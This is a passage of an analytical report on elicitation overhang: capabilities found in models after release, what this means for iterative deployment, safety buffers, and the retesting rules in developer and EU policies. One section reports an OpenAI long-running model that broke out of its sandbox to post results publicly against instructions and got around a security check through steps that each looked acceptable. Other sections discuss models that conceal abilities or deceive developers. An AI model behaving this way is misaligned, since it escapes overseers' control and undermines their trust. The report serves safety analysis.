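of ordinary progress. AISI's 2025 estimate for hacking tasks was a doubling time of about eight months, so a method that doubled task length would be worth eight months. AISI called its figure an upper bound on the doubling time, which makes eight months the most that such a method would be worth.

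Later estimates of the doubling time are shorter. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, reports that in February AISI estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months since late 2024. That figure is for tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The research firm Lyptus Research used METR's method with ten professional security experts and estimated 5.7 months for models since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The table shows how many months of progress a gain represents at each rate.

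| Gain in task length | Doubling every 8 months | Every 5.7 months | Every 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 4.7 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| 2 times | 8.0 | 5.7 | 4.7 |
| 3.4 times | 14.1 | 10.1 | 8.3 |
| 10 times | 26.6 | 18.9 | 15.6 |

The same elicitation method is equivalent to fewer months of progress when ordinary progress is faster. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have since far exceeded both of AISI's trends, and AISI doesn't know whether they mark a faster one. If they do, the estimates in months will shrink again. The estimates can therefore fall without the elicitation gap closing.

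The row for 3.4 times comes from Lyptus's own tests. With two million tokens per task, GPT-5.3 Codex had a time horizon of 3.1 hours. When the testers reran its failures with ten million tokens, the horizon rose to 10.5 hours, according to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the study. At Lyptus's doubling time, that increase equals about ten months of progress. The extra tokens probably account for less than that, because rerunning only the failures gives the model a second chance at them without putting its successes at risk. Even with no extra tokens, one rerun would raise the success rate from 50 to 75 percent on a task the model solves half the time.

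A more basic problem with converting gains into months of progress is that ordinary progress already includes better elicitation. Each new model comes with newer scaffolds and more training in how to use tools, so ten months of progress includes more than improvement in the weights. A method that adds ten months to an old model may already be built into newer models.

Compute-equivalent gains can also be converted into months, though less reliably. If developers quadruple the training compute of their best models each year, a fivefold gain would be worth about 14 months, a ninefold gain about 19 months, and a twentyfold gain more than two years. These are overestimates, because models also improve through better algorithms and data, so a developer would reach the same score sooner.

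Gains from better elicitation can be compared with the lag between open-weight and closed models. In July 2026 AISI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the closed ones by 4 to 7 months on hacking tasks, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. If the time horizon doubles every 4.7 months, a method that doubled an open-weight model's time horizon would cover most or all of that lag. Owners of closed models could use the same method, so the lag might not change, but the open-weight model would be able to do what the closed one could do a few months earlier.

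### Is the overhang large and growing?

Gabriel Alfour, who has studied open models at the AI company Conjecture, wrote the LessWrong post on AI overhang. The post and its replies date from when GPT-5 was new, before most of the 2026 measurements. Alfour argues that companies put far more research into improving their latest models than into finding out what any existing model can do, and that few people still study GPT-3 or Llama 2. In his view, a company that started its next model only once it was confident it had got everything out of the current one would leave a much smaller overhang.

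Alfour said the overhang had grown in some respects, because companies were racing to scale up, and shrunk in others, because people had already found the easy gains. Alfour thought an hour spent learning prompting techniques still brought large returns, so testers would overestimate a system's safety unless they were better at elicitation than the engineers of the next two, five or ten years.

The commenter who thought the overhang had shrunk or held steady since GPT-4 proposed a way to bound it. Reinforcement learning should bring out most of what a model can do, at the same inference budget, on the kinds of task it trains on. It may bring out less on messier work with goals that are hard to check. A cautious tester can set a rough ceiling by assuming that the model could do the messier work as well as it does its training tasks, though the commenter admitted that "as well" is hard to define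 across such different tasks. Another participant objected that a rough bound may be useful but can't give a high level of assurance about abilities that nobody has thought to look for.

The first commenter also thought that far heavier use of inference compute, costing as much as a human worker's wages or much more, might move a model forward by 6 to 12 months, though the price would make this somewhat impractical. GPT-5 was already fairly expensive at its highest reasoning setting, and extra compute seemed to bring modest returns. The same objector replied that a sensible use of compute can still leave plenty of headroom. Lyptus's ten-month figure falls within the commenter's range but is based on only five times as many tokens. If later models can use 10 to 50 times as many, as AISI found in hacking, 6 to 12 months may be too low for hacking.

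Another commenter doubted that the best scaffold available in three years would clearly help more than waiting six months for a better model. On SWE-bench, Claude Opus 4 solved about 67 percent of problems with only a command line and 74 percent with a better scaffold. METR had worked hard to tune its own scaffolds, but OpenAI's further training of its models had helped far more. The commenter took the idea of a post-training overhang more seriously, since reasoning models had shown that one existed. How much of the gain from reasoning models was elicitation is still disputed.

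A sceptic asked for a concrete task that current models fail at but could do with better elicitation. Alfour answered with a list of methods, such as fine-tuning, scaffolding and sampling, and added that in three years people would know far more about using the same models, even if nobody could name an example yet. GPT-3's first users didn't predict the value of having it write out its steps, which supports this argument. But the argument is weak evidence about the size of the overhang, since it would apply equally to a model with nothing left to find.

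Part of the disagreement may come from differences in how much effort people have put into elicitation for each task. When Anthropic had Claude run a small shop, the company thought that many of Claude's mistakes came from a lack of scaffolding and that better tools would fix them. One participant guessed that the scaffolding for such experiments had received less than a tenth of the work that went into Claude Code. Someone else pointed out that models are worse at operating a browser than at programming, so more mistakes in the browser don't prove a larger gap.

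One participant argued that the overhang might grow for a reason unrelated to effort. Current elicitation methods will probably fail on sufficiently advanced systems, and they may fail gradually. Testers would then miss slightly more capabilities with each generation of models, without any clear sign of it. No measurement yet supports or refutes this, and comparing known methods could not detect it.

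The sceptic's question suggested a better test: whether the best models from 6, 12 or 18 months ago could reach today's level with the best elicitation. So far, they have not done so on SWE-bench Verified. Even in the best scaffold any team built for it, Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed well behind Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, and newer releases of Qwen Code did not significantly improve an unchanged model. Both results come from programming, where developers have worked hardest on elicitation and the remaining overhang is probably smallest.

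## Whether sudden discoveries undermine iterative deployment

Developers plan to learn from each AI system how to make the next one safe. An elicitation overhang threatens that plan because people can find a large new ability in a model that is already in use. A developer that has taken only small steps in training may then face a large increase in what its model can do.

### The case for learning from each release

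In March 2025 OpenAI explained its reasons for iterative deployment in *How we think about safety and alignment*, which contrasts two views of AI progress. In a "discontinuous world", AI goes suddenly from solving toy problems to changing the world. Developers can only practise for that moment, and they should treat today's systems with more caution than their abilities seem to need. OpenAI writes that it took this approach with GPT-2, which it at first withheld for fear of misuse. In a continuous world, each system is a little more useful than the last, and developers learn from one how to make the next one safe. OpenAI now holds the continuous view and considers steady improvement an advantage for safety, because society can adapt gradually and real use reveals threats that guide the next safeguards.

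In *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), a response to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, Boaz Barak argues that if progress is continuous, "we have more than one chance to get it right". Barak, a computer scientist who works on safety at OpenAI, expects increasingly large accidents long before any catastrophe, and people can learn from each one.

The argument against relying on this runs as follows.

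1. Iterative deployment means learning from each system and applying the lessons to the next.
2. The lessons carry over if the next system is only a little more capable.
3. Developers judge "a little" by observed capability.
4. Observed capability can rise sharply while the weights stay the same.
5. So training in small steps does not guarantee that the world will meet new abilities in small steps.

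The conclusion is only that iterative deployment is not guaranteed to prevent large jumps in capability. How often such jumps happen and whether they do harm remain open questions. There is good evidence that observed capability can rise while a model's weights stay fixed, including the original GPT-3's improvement when given worked examples. It is easier to dispute the claim that developers judge the size of a step by observed capability, since they could use a more dependable measure.

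OpenAI's statement calls insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones, and adds that anyone planning to share a model's weights should consider how a malicious user could modify them, for example by fine-tuning. These caveats cover new models and open weights, but not a closed model that turns out, months after release, to do more than its developer thought.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected to the statement for a related reason. According to Fortune (2025), he accused the company of rewriting its history and of favouring release unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. An undiscovered ability produces no such evidence, so a developer that followed this rule would release a model with a dangerous overhang as readily as a harmless one.

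### Predictable loss and unpredictable abilities

A developer could try to keep its steps small by monitoring training instead of what the model has done so far. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) explain in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* why this works for some purposes and fails for others. A language model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, falls along a smooth curve as developers increase the model's size, data and training time together. The curve is regular enough for a company to calculate in advance what a larger model will cost and roughly how good it will be overall.

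Individual abilities can change suddenly as models grow, even while average performance improves gradually. Every version of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1 percent of three-digit additions right. The version with 13 billion got 8 percent, and the one with 175 billion got 80 percent. Gopher, a DeepMind model, scored under 30 percent on a broad knowledge exam below 6 billion parameters, little better than guessing, and reached 60 percent at 280 billion. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, which is harder to predict day by day than as a seasonal average. A model's average performance covers so many tasks that a sudden change in one barely moves it.

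Those jumps came from building larger models, but surprises can also come after a model is finished. Because a language model accepts any text, whole areas of ability can stay unknown until somebody supplies the right input. Ganguli and colleagues gave language models a task that they think no language model should do, and that the models had not been built for: predicting from a short description whether a defendant would reoffend. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63 percent of the time, close to the 66 percent of COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring system. It was also biased, wrongly predicting reoffending 2.2 times as often for Black defendants as for white ones when the description mentioned race, compared with 1.9 times for COMPAS.

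Two models can have nearly the same loss and differ greatly on the one task that matters, so loss is a poor substitute for observed capability as a measure of how big a step a new model is. Ganguli and colleagues also think that predictable overall gains make large models a safe investment, which encourages developers to build them even though their unpredictable abilities make it hard to foresee the effects of releasing them.

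### Whether anyone can see a jump coming

Sudden discoveries would matter much less if developers could foresee jumps in capability and prepare for them. In 2022 the AI safety researchers Ethan Perez and Neel Nanda argued that this might be possible. They looked at seven BIG-Bench tasks on which accuracy stayed flat as models grew and then rose sharply, and found that the probability the models gave to the correct answer had been rising smoothly all along. Someone tracking that probability could have known the ability was coming before any model showed it.

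Both curves can be true because errors compound over the tokens of an answer, as they do over the steps of a solution. If an answer counts only when all ten of its tokens are right, raising the accuracy on each token from 50 to 95 percent raises the score from about 0.1 to 60 percent, so steady progress on tokens looks like a sudden jump in answers. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) surveyed published benchmarks and found that sudden abilities appeared only under particular ways of scoring and disappeared when the scoring changed. It also showed that choosing a suitable score could make image models seem to gain abilities suddenly.

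Gwern was not persuaded, because Perez and Nanda had shown the smooth curves behind the tasks that jumped but not the curves behind the tasks that stayed flat. If those were smooth too, nobody could use smoothness to predict which tasks would jump, or when. He also pointed out that a smooth curve does not prove that the change inside the model was smooth, because a network's internal structure sometimes changes abruptly during training with hardly any effect on the overall loss.

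Gwern's point about prompts bears most directly on elicitation overhang. A curve of scores against model size shows performance with one particular prompt. On "Web of Lies", a new prompt had just turned PaLM's flat curve into a steep one. A forecast based on the flat curve would have missed this improvement, and Gwern saw no reason to think that the new prompt was the best possible one either.

Perez and Nanda narrowed their claim to what they thought the trend could show, which was whether a worrying behaviour would eventually appear, but not exactly when. Nanda said his own research on grokking still led him to expect abrupt changes to be important. Others in the discussion doubted that the method would work for the behaviours that matter most. The probability of a correct answer to a sum is easy to measure, but there is no obvious equivalent for a model's tendency to conceal what it can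 do. The signal can mislead even for ordinary questions. In one published example, the probabilities of right and wrong answers rose together as models grew, and separated only at a much larger scale.

One participant suggested hiding the large models' results from a forecaster as a fair test of whether the small models are enough to predict them. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) came close to this by fine-tuning small models that could not yet do a task when given examples in the prompt, then using the results to predict how large a model would have to be before it could. In some cases the prediction was accurate even though the small models had been trained with only a quarter of the computation at which the ability appeared.

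This partly answers Gwern, because light training reveals progress that a weak prompt hides. But the researchers had to know which task to train on, and they were predicting results under a familiar kind of prompt. To forecast the effect of step-by-step reasoning in May 2020, someone would first have had to think of the method. Jumps in capability between models of different sizes therefore look more foreseeable than jumps from a new way of using one model.

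### Three kinds of continuity

"Continuous progress" can mean at least three things. The weights are continuous if the amount of computation and data used in training changes only a little from one model to the next. Observed capability is continuous if scores rise in small steps. The situations a model is used in are continuous if there are only small changes in conditions such as who uses it, what they ask for, which tools it has and how long it works before a person looks at the result.

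Two cases are relevant to whether sudden discoveries undermine iterative deployment. They are GPT-3 in 2020 and a later OpenAI model for long-running tasks that disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what happened when staff began to use the second model.

| Continuity in | GPT-3, summer 2020 | OpenAI's long-running model, 2026 |
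|---|---|---|
| Weights | Complete: nobody changed them | Broken to an unknown extent by new training |
| Observed capability | Broken: it went from failing multi-step problems to solving many | Broken: it solved a famous open problem |
| Situations | Mostly kept: a person still read each piece of text | Broken: it worked alone for hours or longer and kept going when something blocked it |

GPT-3's newly discovered reasoning ability did little to upset whatever OpenAI had learned about the model. GPT-3 could only write text for a person to read, so lessons about offensive output or spam would still have applied. A bigger change, unrelated to reasoning, came from AI Dungeon, a game whose developer had fine-tuned GPT-3 for fantasy role-play. Ganguli and colleagues recount that players found inputs that made the model discuss any topic, so the game became a back door to all of GPT-3.

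The long-running model caused problems that its tests had not predicted. In one trial, OpenAI told it to post its results only to the company's internal chat, but the benchmark's instructions were to post them on a public website. The model followed the benchmark's instructions. It spent about an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox meant to keep it off the internet, then posted the results publicly. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them. In another case, the model got around a security check by taking steps that each looked acceptable on its own.

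OpenAI paused access, turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to keep its instructions in mind for longer, and added monitoring that covers whole sessions instead of single actions. It then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion over the next several weeks. OpenAI presents this as support for iterative deployment, and it is, because the company found a failure that its tests had missed and fixed it before many people had the model. But this depended on only staff having access, somebody watching, and OpenAI being able to switch the model off. OpenAI quickly closed the public submission, but even then other contestants had already seen the method, and a series of later record entries built on it. The method was a harmless way to train small models faster, but a dangerous one could have spread in the same way.

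These cases suggest that iterative deployment depends most on models being used under similar conditions from one release to the next. A release usually shows what happens when certain people use a model in certain ways, and that lesson holds for as long as those conditions do. A new scaffold can put the same model into conditions that nobody has tested, so a lesson may stop holding even if the weights haven't changed. Lessons can also carry over to a quite different model, as when a filter that catches requests for malware works just as well in front of it.

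Observed capability matters mainly because it changes the situations in which people use models. Few people let a model work alone for days unless it can do something useful in that time. After players found that GPT-3 could reason in steps, years passed before anyone relied on a model in that way, which left time to adapt. There was no such interval with Claude Mythos Preview, because the short messages that led it to a new attack on a reduced version of the AES cipher also started three days of largely unsupervised work.

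OpenAI has since tried to make the steps between situations smaller. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out separate safeguards for research in sandboxes, staff use and public release. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from that September, went further by proposing that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. It concedes that such documents are hard to make rigorous because of "emergent complexity" at each new level of capability. Staging helps with abilities that staff discover before release, but an ability found a year after release has already passed through every stage.

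### Reasons to expect the lessons to hold anyway

A discovery that doesn't change a model's weights doesn't change the tendencies it acquired in training. If a developer has spent months establishing that a model refuses certain requests and does not lie to its users, finding a better prompt is no particular reason to expect the opposite. This is an advantage over a new model, whose tendencies the developer has to check from scratch.

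However, developers measured those tendencies under particular conditions. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions late in long sessions, so a model that follows instructions reliably for ten minutes may not do so for ten hours. Longer runs also give rare behaviour more chances to appear. Suppose a model does something unacceptable on one step in 10,000. A 50-step task would go wrong 0.5 percent of the time, and a tester who ran a hundred of them would probably see nothing. If a new scaffold let the same model run 5,000-step tasks, 39 percent of them would go wrong, even though the rate per step had not changed.

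Another reply is that a popular model has millions of users, who will find its abilities early and one at a time. The history of step-by-step reasoning partly supports this. Paul Christiano, who worked at OpenAI when it made GPT-3, writes in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023) that people came up with the method independently several times within two months of GPT-3's release. He adds that OpenAI staff had discussed it before they trained the model. Although outsiders had a demonstration, the method spread slowly. Christiano attributes this to limited access to GPT-3 and to the method not yet working very well.

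Users also find some abilities more easily than others. Within days, they found that o3 was good at working out where photographs were taken, but few would pay for the computation behind the attack on HAWK. People who find a harmful ability may also keep quiet about it. Early, piecemeal discovery is therefore more likely for harmless abilities that are cheap to elicit than for the ones a developer would most want to hear about.

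A discovery may also only bring forward an ability that the next model would have shown without the new method. Most estimated gains are equivalent to a modest number of months of ordinary progress, and society can probably cope with an ability arriving that much earlier. But the discovery comes without the new tests and safeguards that would have accompanied the next model. The method will usually work on the next model too, making it more capable than anyone had planned for. Without the method, the next model might not have shown the ability at all.

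### Failures that nobody can learn from

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejects the optimistic view for reasons that do not depend on elicitation. In his essay *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argues that people must align AI correctly on the "first critical try". He thinks people can watch a system fail and correct it below a certain level of capability, but above that level a misaligned system would kill everyone, so nobody could learn from the failure.

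Yudkowsky accepts that weaker systems can teach a great deal. He doubts that the lessons will still apply to much more capable systems, because those have options that weaker ones lack. His example is an AI that behaves well in order to deceive its developers. Weak systems can't do this successfully, so developers would encounter the problem late. He reasons that if this problem appears about as late as the average one, roughly half of all the alignment problems of superintelligence will appear even later.

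He made the same point in reply to Barak: "Continuous motion between those points does not change the need to generalize across them." Barak answered that there would be a long series of models, each tested in the real world, and that developers would only have to carry their lessons from one to the next. Barak argued that if models developed a tendency to secretly pursue their own goals, it would grow gradually and cause visible failures early on. He finds it implausible that models would hide their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else.

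Another participant described how that could go wrong. Suppose that models above some capability level hide well enough to escape detection, and that taking over requires a much higher level. Researchers could then study only the models that hide badly, which may differ in important ways from those that hide well, and their methods would have to work across the whole gap between the two levels. In his 2022 essay *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano agrees that there is a first critical try, but thinks experiments before it can teach something useful.

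Elicitation overhang makes Yudkowsky's worry worse in one respect. He pictures a developer building a more powerful system and turning it on, a decision that somebody could stop. With a large enough overhang, a system could pass the critical level after its release, when a user wrote a better scaffold, without anyone having made such a decision. Barak writes that he does not believe an alignment method will work one day and fail completely after a 16-hour run on 200,000 chips, but a new scaffold can take less time than that and requires no such run.

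Better scaffolding leaves a model's weights unchanged, which counts in Barak's favour, since he expects its tendencies to stay much the same. The dispute is then about whether good behaviour under one set of conditions predicts good behaviour when a model can do much more, and the incidents at OpenAI are a small piece of evidence that it sometimes doesn't. The gains researchers have measured are equivalent to months of progress on particular kinds of task. Nothing found so far suggests that one good scaffold would have raised a released model to the level Yudkowsky has in mind.

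### Closing the gap early

If overhangs cause sudden jumps in progress, one response is to look for hidden abilities now, so that fewer remain to be found later. Christiano argued for this in 2023 in the case of language model agents, which are models with scaffolds that let them carry out tasks. Companies were then investing billions of dollars in larger models. If they were investing only millions in agents, he wrote, the neglected improvements would pile up like "dry tinder", and a small extra investment could later set off a rapid advance. Finding these improvements early would use up the easy gains while models were still weak.

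The same work speeds up AI progress today, and Christiano tried to weigh the two effects. He guessed that improving agents enough to bring AI forward by one day would give back about half a day later, and he thought any figure from 0 to 0.9 was reasonable. He also guessed that a day is worth at least twice as much once AI is very powerful, because researchers will have more realistic systems to study and governments will be paying attention. If r is the share of a day that comes back and v is how much more a later day is worth, the net gain from one day of acceleration is

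net gain = r × v − 1

With his central guesses, this is 0.5 × 2 − 1 = 0, so the two effects cancel. The result is a gain of 0.8 days if r is 0.9 and a loss of one day if r is 0. Christiano called himself ambivalent and leaned slightly towards thinking that better agents help, partly because they work in steps that people can read. But he would have been hesitant to speed up agents deliberately for safety, and he advised others against it.

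He was much more confident that people should publish what existing models can do. He thought most of the danger over the following few years came from possibly being taken by surprise. He guessed, wildly by his own account, that the benefits of sharing such information were five to ten times the harm from faster progress.

The argument has weak points, some of which Christiano raises himself. He notes that some people think r is negative, because acceleration now could build momentum and lead to more acceleration later. He also points out that r cannot be positive for every kind of work, because speeding up everything by a day brings the future a day closer. r should be highest in the areas with the least investment, which in 2023 included agents. Developers have since put great effort into coding agents, so the case for closing the gap early is now stronger for neglected areas, such as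 web browsing or running a small business, than for code.

### A discovery between two releases

Whether a sudden discovery undermines iterative deployment depends on its size and on who holds the weights, as an invented example shows. Suppose a developer releases a model every four months, with capability measured in months of ordinary progress. The first three models are at levels 0, 4 and 8 when they come out. The developer has tested its safeguards for abilities up to six months ahead of what it has seen. Everyone else, including governments and software companies, prepares for each level by the date ordinary releases would reach it.

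In this scenario, somebody finds a method that makes every model more capable two months after the first release. A developer with closed weights notices a month later and blocks the method, but a developer with open weights cannot block it. The table shows how long people can use capabilities that nobody has prepared for.

| Size of discovery | First model's new level | When releases would have reached it | Unprepared exposure, closed weights | Unprepared exposure, open weights |
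|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 | Month 4 | None | None |
| 10 months | 10 | Month 12 | 1 month | 10 months |
| 20 months | 20 | Month 20 | 1 month | 18 months |

The smallest discovery does no damage with either model, because the safeguards already covered it. For the two larger discoveries, whether the weights are open matters more than the size of the jump. A closed model's exposure ends when the developer acts, however big the discovery was, although a month at level 20 could be far more harmful than a month at level 10. An open model's exposure grows with the size of the discovery. The table understates the open model's exposure, since anyone who has the weights can train the safeguards away.

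The discovery also affects the next release. The second model was going to come out at level 4 with safeguards good up to level 10, but the 10-month method would raise it to level 14. A developer that noticed the method in month 3 and needs three months to build better safeguards should therefore delay the release from month 4 to month 6. Iterative deployment has worked in this case, because the method was found on a weaker model before the stronger one came out. If nobody had found the method until month 5, the second model would already have been in use, and the discovery would have raised it to level 14 without warning.

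Open models usually trail closed ones by some months. Suppose a closed model is 6 months ahead when an open model is released. If a newly discovered method improved both models by the equivalent of 3 months of progress, the open model would still be behind what the closed model could already do. A method equivalent to 10 months of progress would put the open model 4 months beyond anything yet seen. It would put the closed model 16 months beyond the open model's level at release, but the closed model's owner could watch for the method and block it.

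The problem also shrinks with time. Twenty months after the first release, ordinary models have reached level 20, so a discovery that adds 20 months of progress to the old open model no longer gives anyone an ability that the world has had no chance to prepare for. In this example, an open model can surprise people only while its overhang, in months, exceeds its age. Real models' abilities are too uneven to be captured by a single number. Mythos Preview gained far more in code-breaking than in anything else people found in it that summer, and a model can be years out of date in most abilities while one still exceeds what anyone has prepared for.

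## How release decisions allow for abilities not yet found

The developer in the last example was safe from the smallest discovery because it had tested its safeguards for abilities six months beyond any it had seen. Real developers have to decide how far ahead to prepare, how hard to search before a release and when to test again afterwards. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety policy that covers these decisions. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice also covers them, and companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

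### The size of a safety buffer

Davidson, Denain and colleagues estimated how much extra training compute it would take to match the gains from post-training enhancements. They concluded that if people can cheaply improve a model after its release, the developer should start protecting it before its test results reach the dangerous level. The gap between the level at which protections start and the dangerous level is called a safety buffer.

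Measured in months of ordinary progress, the buffer has to be at least

buffer = g + r × (t + d)

Here g is the elicitation gap that the testers leave, r is how many months of progress new methods add to the model per calendar month, t is the months between tests, and d is the months the developer needs to respond to a bad result.

In an invented example, testers miss three months' worth of ability, new methods add half a month of progress per month, and the developer needs one month to respond. With a test every six months, the buffer must be 3 + 0.5 × (6 + 1) = 6.5 months. The table gives the result for other intervals and for two harder cases. In one, a single discovery adds another ten months. In the other, the developer releases newer models between full tests, so capability rises by one month per month.

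| Months between tests | Same model, steady gains | Same model, plus a 10-month discovery | Newer models between tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 15 | 7 |
| 6 | 6.5 | 16.5 | 10 |
| 12 | 9.5 | 19.5 | 16 |

Frequent testing helps a lot when elicitation methods improve steadily, but much less against a sudden discovery. Someone can make the discovery the day after a test, so the buffer has to cover the full gain in capability. More frequent tests only shorten the time before the developer notices.

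To use the buffer, a developer has to convert it into a test score. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can complete hacking tasks that take an expert 40 hours, and the length of task that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February 2026. A developer would then start protections when a model can complete 15-hour tasks if the buffer is 6.5 months, or 3.5-hour tasks if it is 16.5 months.

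Large buffers are expensive because the developer pays for protections on models that may not need them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 percent. A developer with a buffer of 16.5 months might carry a similar overhead for more than a year before any of its models was dangerous.

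### The number that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, set a sixfold buffer in "effective compute", a measure that combines the computing power used in training with improvements in algorithms. Anthropic was to retest its models after each fourfold increase in effective compute, or after three months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation.

The sixfold buffer and the fourfold step leave little room for better elicitation. If a model tests just outside the buffer and Anthropic then trains it to just under the next fourfold step, training uses up a factor of four, leaving only a factor of 1.5 (6 ÷ 4) for better elicitation methods. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) gives an illustration in which effective compute grows ninefold a year. At that rate, the buffer equals about 9.8 months of progress, and the fourfold step uses 7.6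 of them, leaving 2.2.

Measured gaps are often larger than that. Most of the enhancements in Davidson and colleagues' survey gave more than a fivefold gain. To absorb a fivefold gain on top of a fourfold step, the buffer would have to be 20 times effective compute, and a twentyfold gain would need a buffer of 80 times. Those multiples overstate what users can still find in current models, but the ten-month gain from giving GPT-5.3 Codex more tokens on hacking tasks is also too large for the buffer. Even if half of that gain came from rerunning the failures, the other half would be more than twice what the buffer leaves after the fourfold step.

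Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure in October 2024 because it judged the science of evaluations too immature to determine how large the buffer should be. It had already had trouble applying the figure. In the October 2024 entry of its public log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026), the company acknowledged that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one area to establish the buffer, and had relied instead on "empirical observations and rough predictions". It thought this posed minimal risk while capability rose fairly smoothly with scale, but said that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

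Anthropic had a good reason to abandon a numerical margin that it could not measure, but outsiders then lost the only figure they could use to check its decisions. From October 2024, its policy required informal forecasts of how much elicitation and further training would raise test results before the next round of testing. The July 2026 version does not specify the size of any margin.

The other documents don't give a size for the buffer either. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) relies on "indicative thresholds", test scores that OpenAI chooses in advance as signs that a model may have become dangerous. A developer could build in a buffer by setting these scores low, but the framework doesn't specify how low.

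Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses "early warning evaluations" with an alert threshold. The threshold is meant to flag a model that might reach a critical level before the next test, so it serves as a buffer. In the first version, from May 2024, the company aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The February 2025 revision replaced those figures with a general intention to test regularly and to adjust the threshold if progress made the buffer too small.

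The EU's code, published in July 2025, explicitly requires a safety margin, but companies decide how large it should be. The margin must allow for tests that failed to bring out a model's full ability and for improvements after the assessment, which are the terms g and r in the formula.

### How hard testers have to search

A more thorough search for a model's abilities reduces g. Anthropic's first policy called for using 1 percent of compute for elicitation. If that meant 1 percent of the compute used to train the model, it would have been enough for the fine-tuning that most of the enhancements in the 2023 survey needed, but it would not have covered the human labour.

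In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the percentage with a requirement to match the effort of likely attackers. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which applied until February 2026, testers had to work on versions of the model without safety training, since refusals can hide an ability. They also had to do at least basic fine-tuning to make the model follow instructions, use tools and refuse less, and to consider what an attacker could gain from scaffolds, further fine-tuning and expert prompting.

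Under this standard, Anthropic had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a dangerous level "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". By "widely accessible" it meant techniques that a moderately resourced group could use without building much infrastructure or having confidential information. It left some headroom for people who might modify or steal the model in the months after testing, but said the size of such effects was very difficult to estimate. Step-by-step prompting in July 2020 would have counted as a surprising advance, so a developer could have met this standard and still missed the technique.

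Testers can also fail to use well-known methods. In the same log entry, Anthropic admits that some of its evaluations lacked basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting and generating several answers and keeping the best. This was more than two years after Wei and colleagues published their results on chain of thought. Anthropic believed there was a low risk that it had substantially underestimated its models, and it began to track such omissions.

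Anthropic's July 2026 policy commits the company to "significant effort" in investigating the case for risk, but sets no minimum and lists no methods. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in advance which evaluations will settle whether a model has crossed a threshold.

Under OpenAI's framework, tests should approximate everything an attacker could get out of the model, so testers use the most capable settings, a version that almost never refuses, and the best scaffolds available at the time. OpenAI still regards any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", and says it takes this uncertainty into account. If a model underperforms on purpose, OpenAI would look for a method that overcomes this or assume a cautious upper bound. Under the EU's code, elicitation should also be up to date and match what realistic attackers could do.

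Matching an attacker's effort can be very expensive for testers. A moderately resourced group could afford the $100,000 that the attack on HAWK cost, but a tester who spent that much on each of 50 abilities would need $5 million for a single model, and would still have to know which 50 to try.

### When a released model gets another test

Anthropic's 2025 policy called for a full assessment of a model, new or existing, after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. Anthropic measured these improvements in calendar time because it had no way to measure their size. An assessment would therefore have been due after six months even if nobody had found a better method. A breakthrough in the first week would not have triggered one automatically, though the company's Responsible Scaling Officer could order one at any time.

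Before October 2024, the interval was three months. Anthropic found that this pushed its teams to test often rather than well, and it once finished three days late because the testers were still improving their elicitation. In the formula, a longer interval raises t but may lower g. With the invented figures above, moving from three months to six adds 1.5 months to the buffer, so the longer interval is better if the extra time lets testers find more than 1.5 months' worth of ability they would otherwise have missed.

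Under the July 2026 policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all the models that the public can use on a given date, which can be up to 30 days before publication. If somebody finds a new ability in a public model the day after that date, the policy may not require Anthropic to report on it for about seven months. Anthropic can act sooner, but the policy requires extra analyses between reports only when Anthropic publicly releases a significantly more capable model or finds that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones. A new method for using a model that is already public does not trigger an extra analysis.

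OpenAI's triggers are events, with no fixed interval. They include a new frontier model, an agent substantially more capable than earlier ones, a significant change in how people can use an existing model (such as a major new feature or permission to fine-tune it), and an unexpectedly large gain from a minor update. All of these follow from OpenAI's own actions, but outsiders invented many of the methods that raised observed capability in the past. For those methods, OpenAI says it monitors elicitation techniques and reassesses its evaluations "as needed".

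The EU's code requires companies to update the safety report on their most capable models at least every six months, and sooner if something material has changed. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's obligations under the AI Act, applies in addition to its Preparedness Framework.

Six months is long compared with how quickly users discovered that o3 could work out where photographs were taken and that GPT-3 could reason step by step. Discoveries like these would be a better trigger for retesting. For instance, a developer could commit to rerunning its tests for dangerous abilities on every model in use whenever a new method raised scores on a standard benchmark by a set amount. OpenAI's promise to monitor techniques comes closest to this, but it doesn't specify how large an improvement would trigger retesting.

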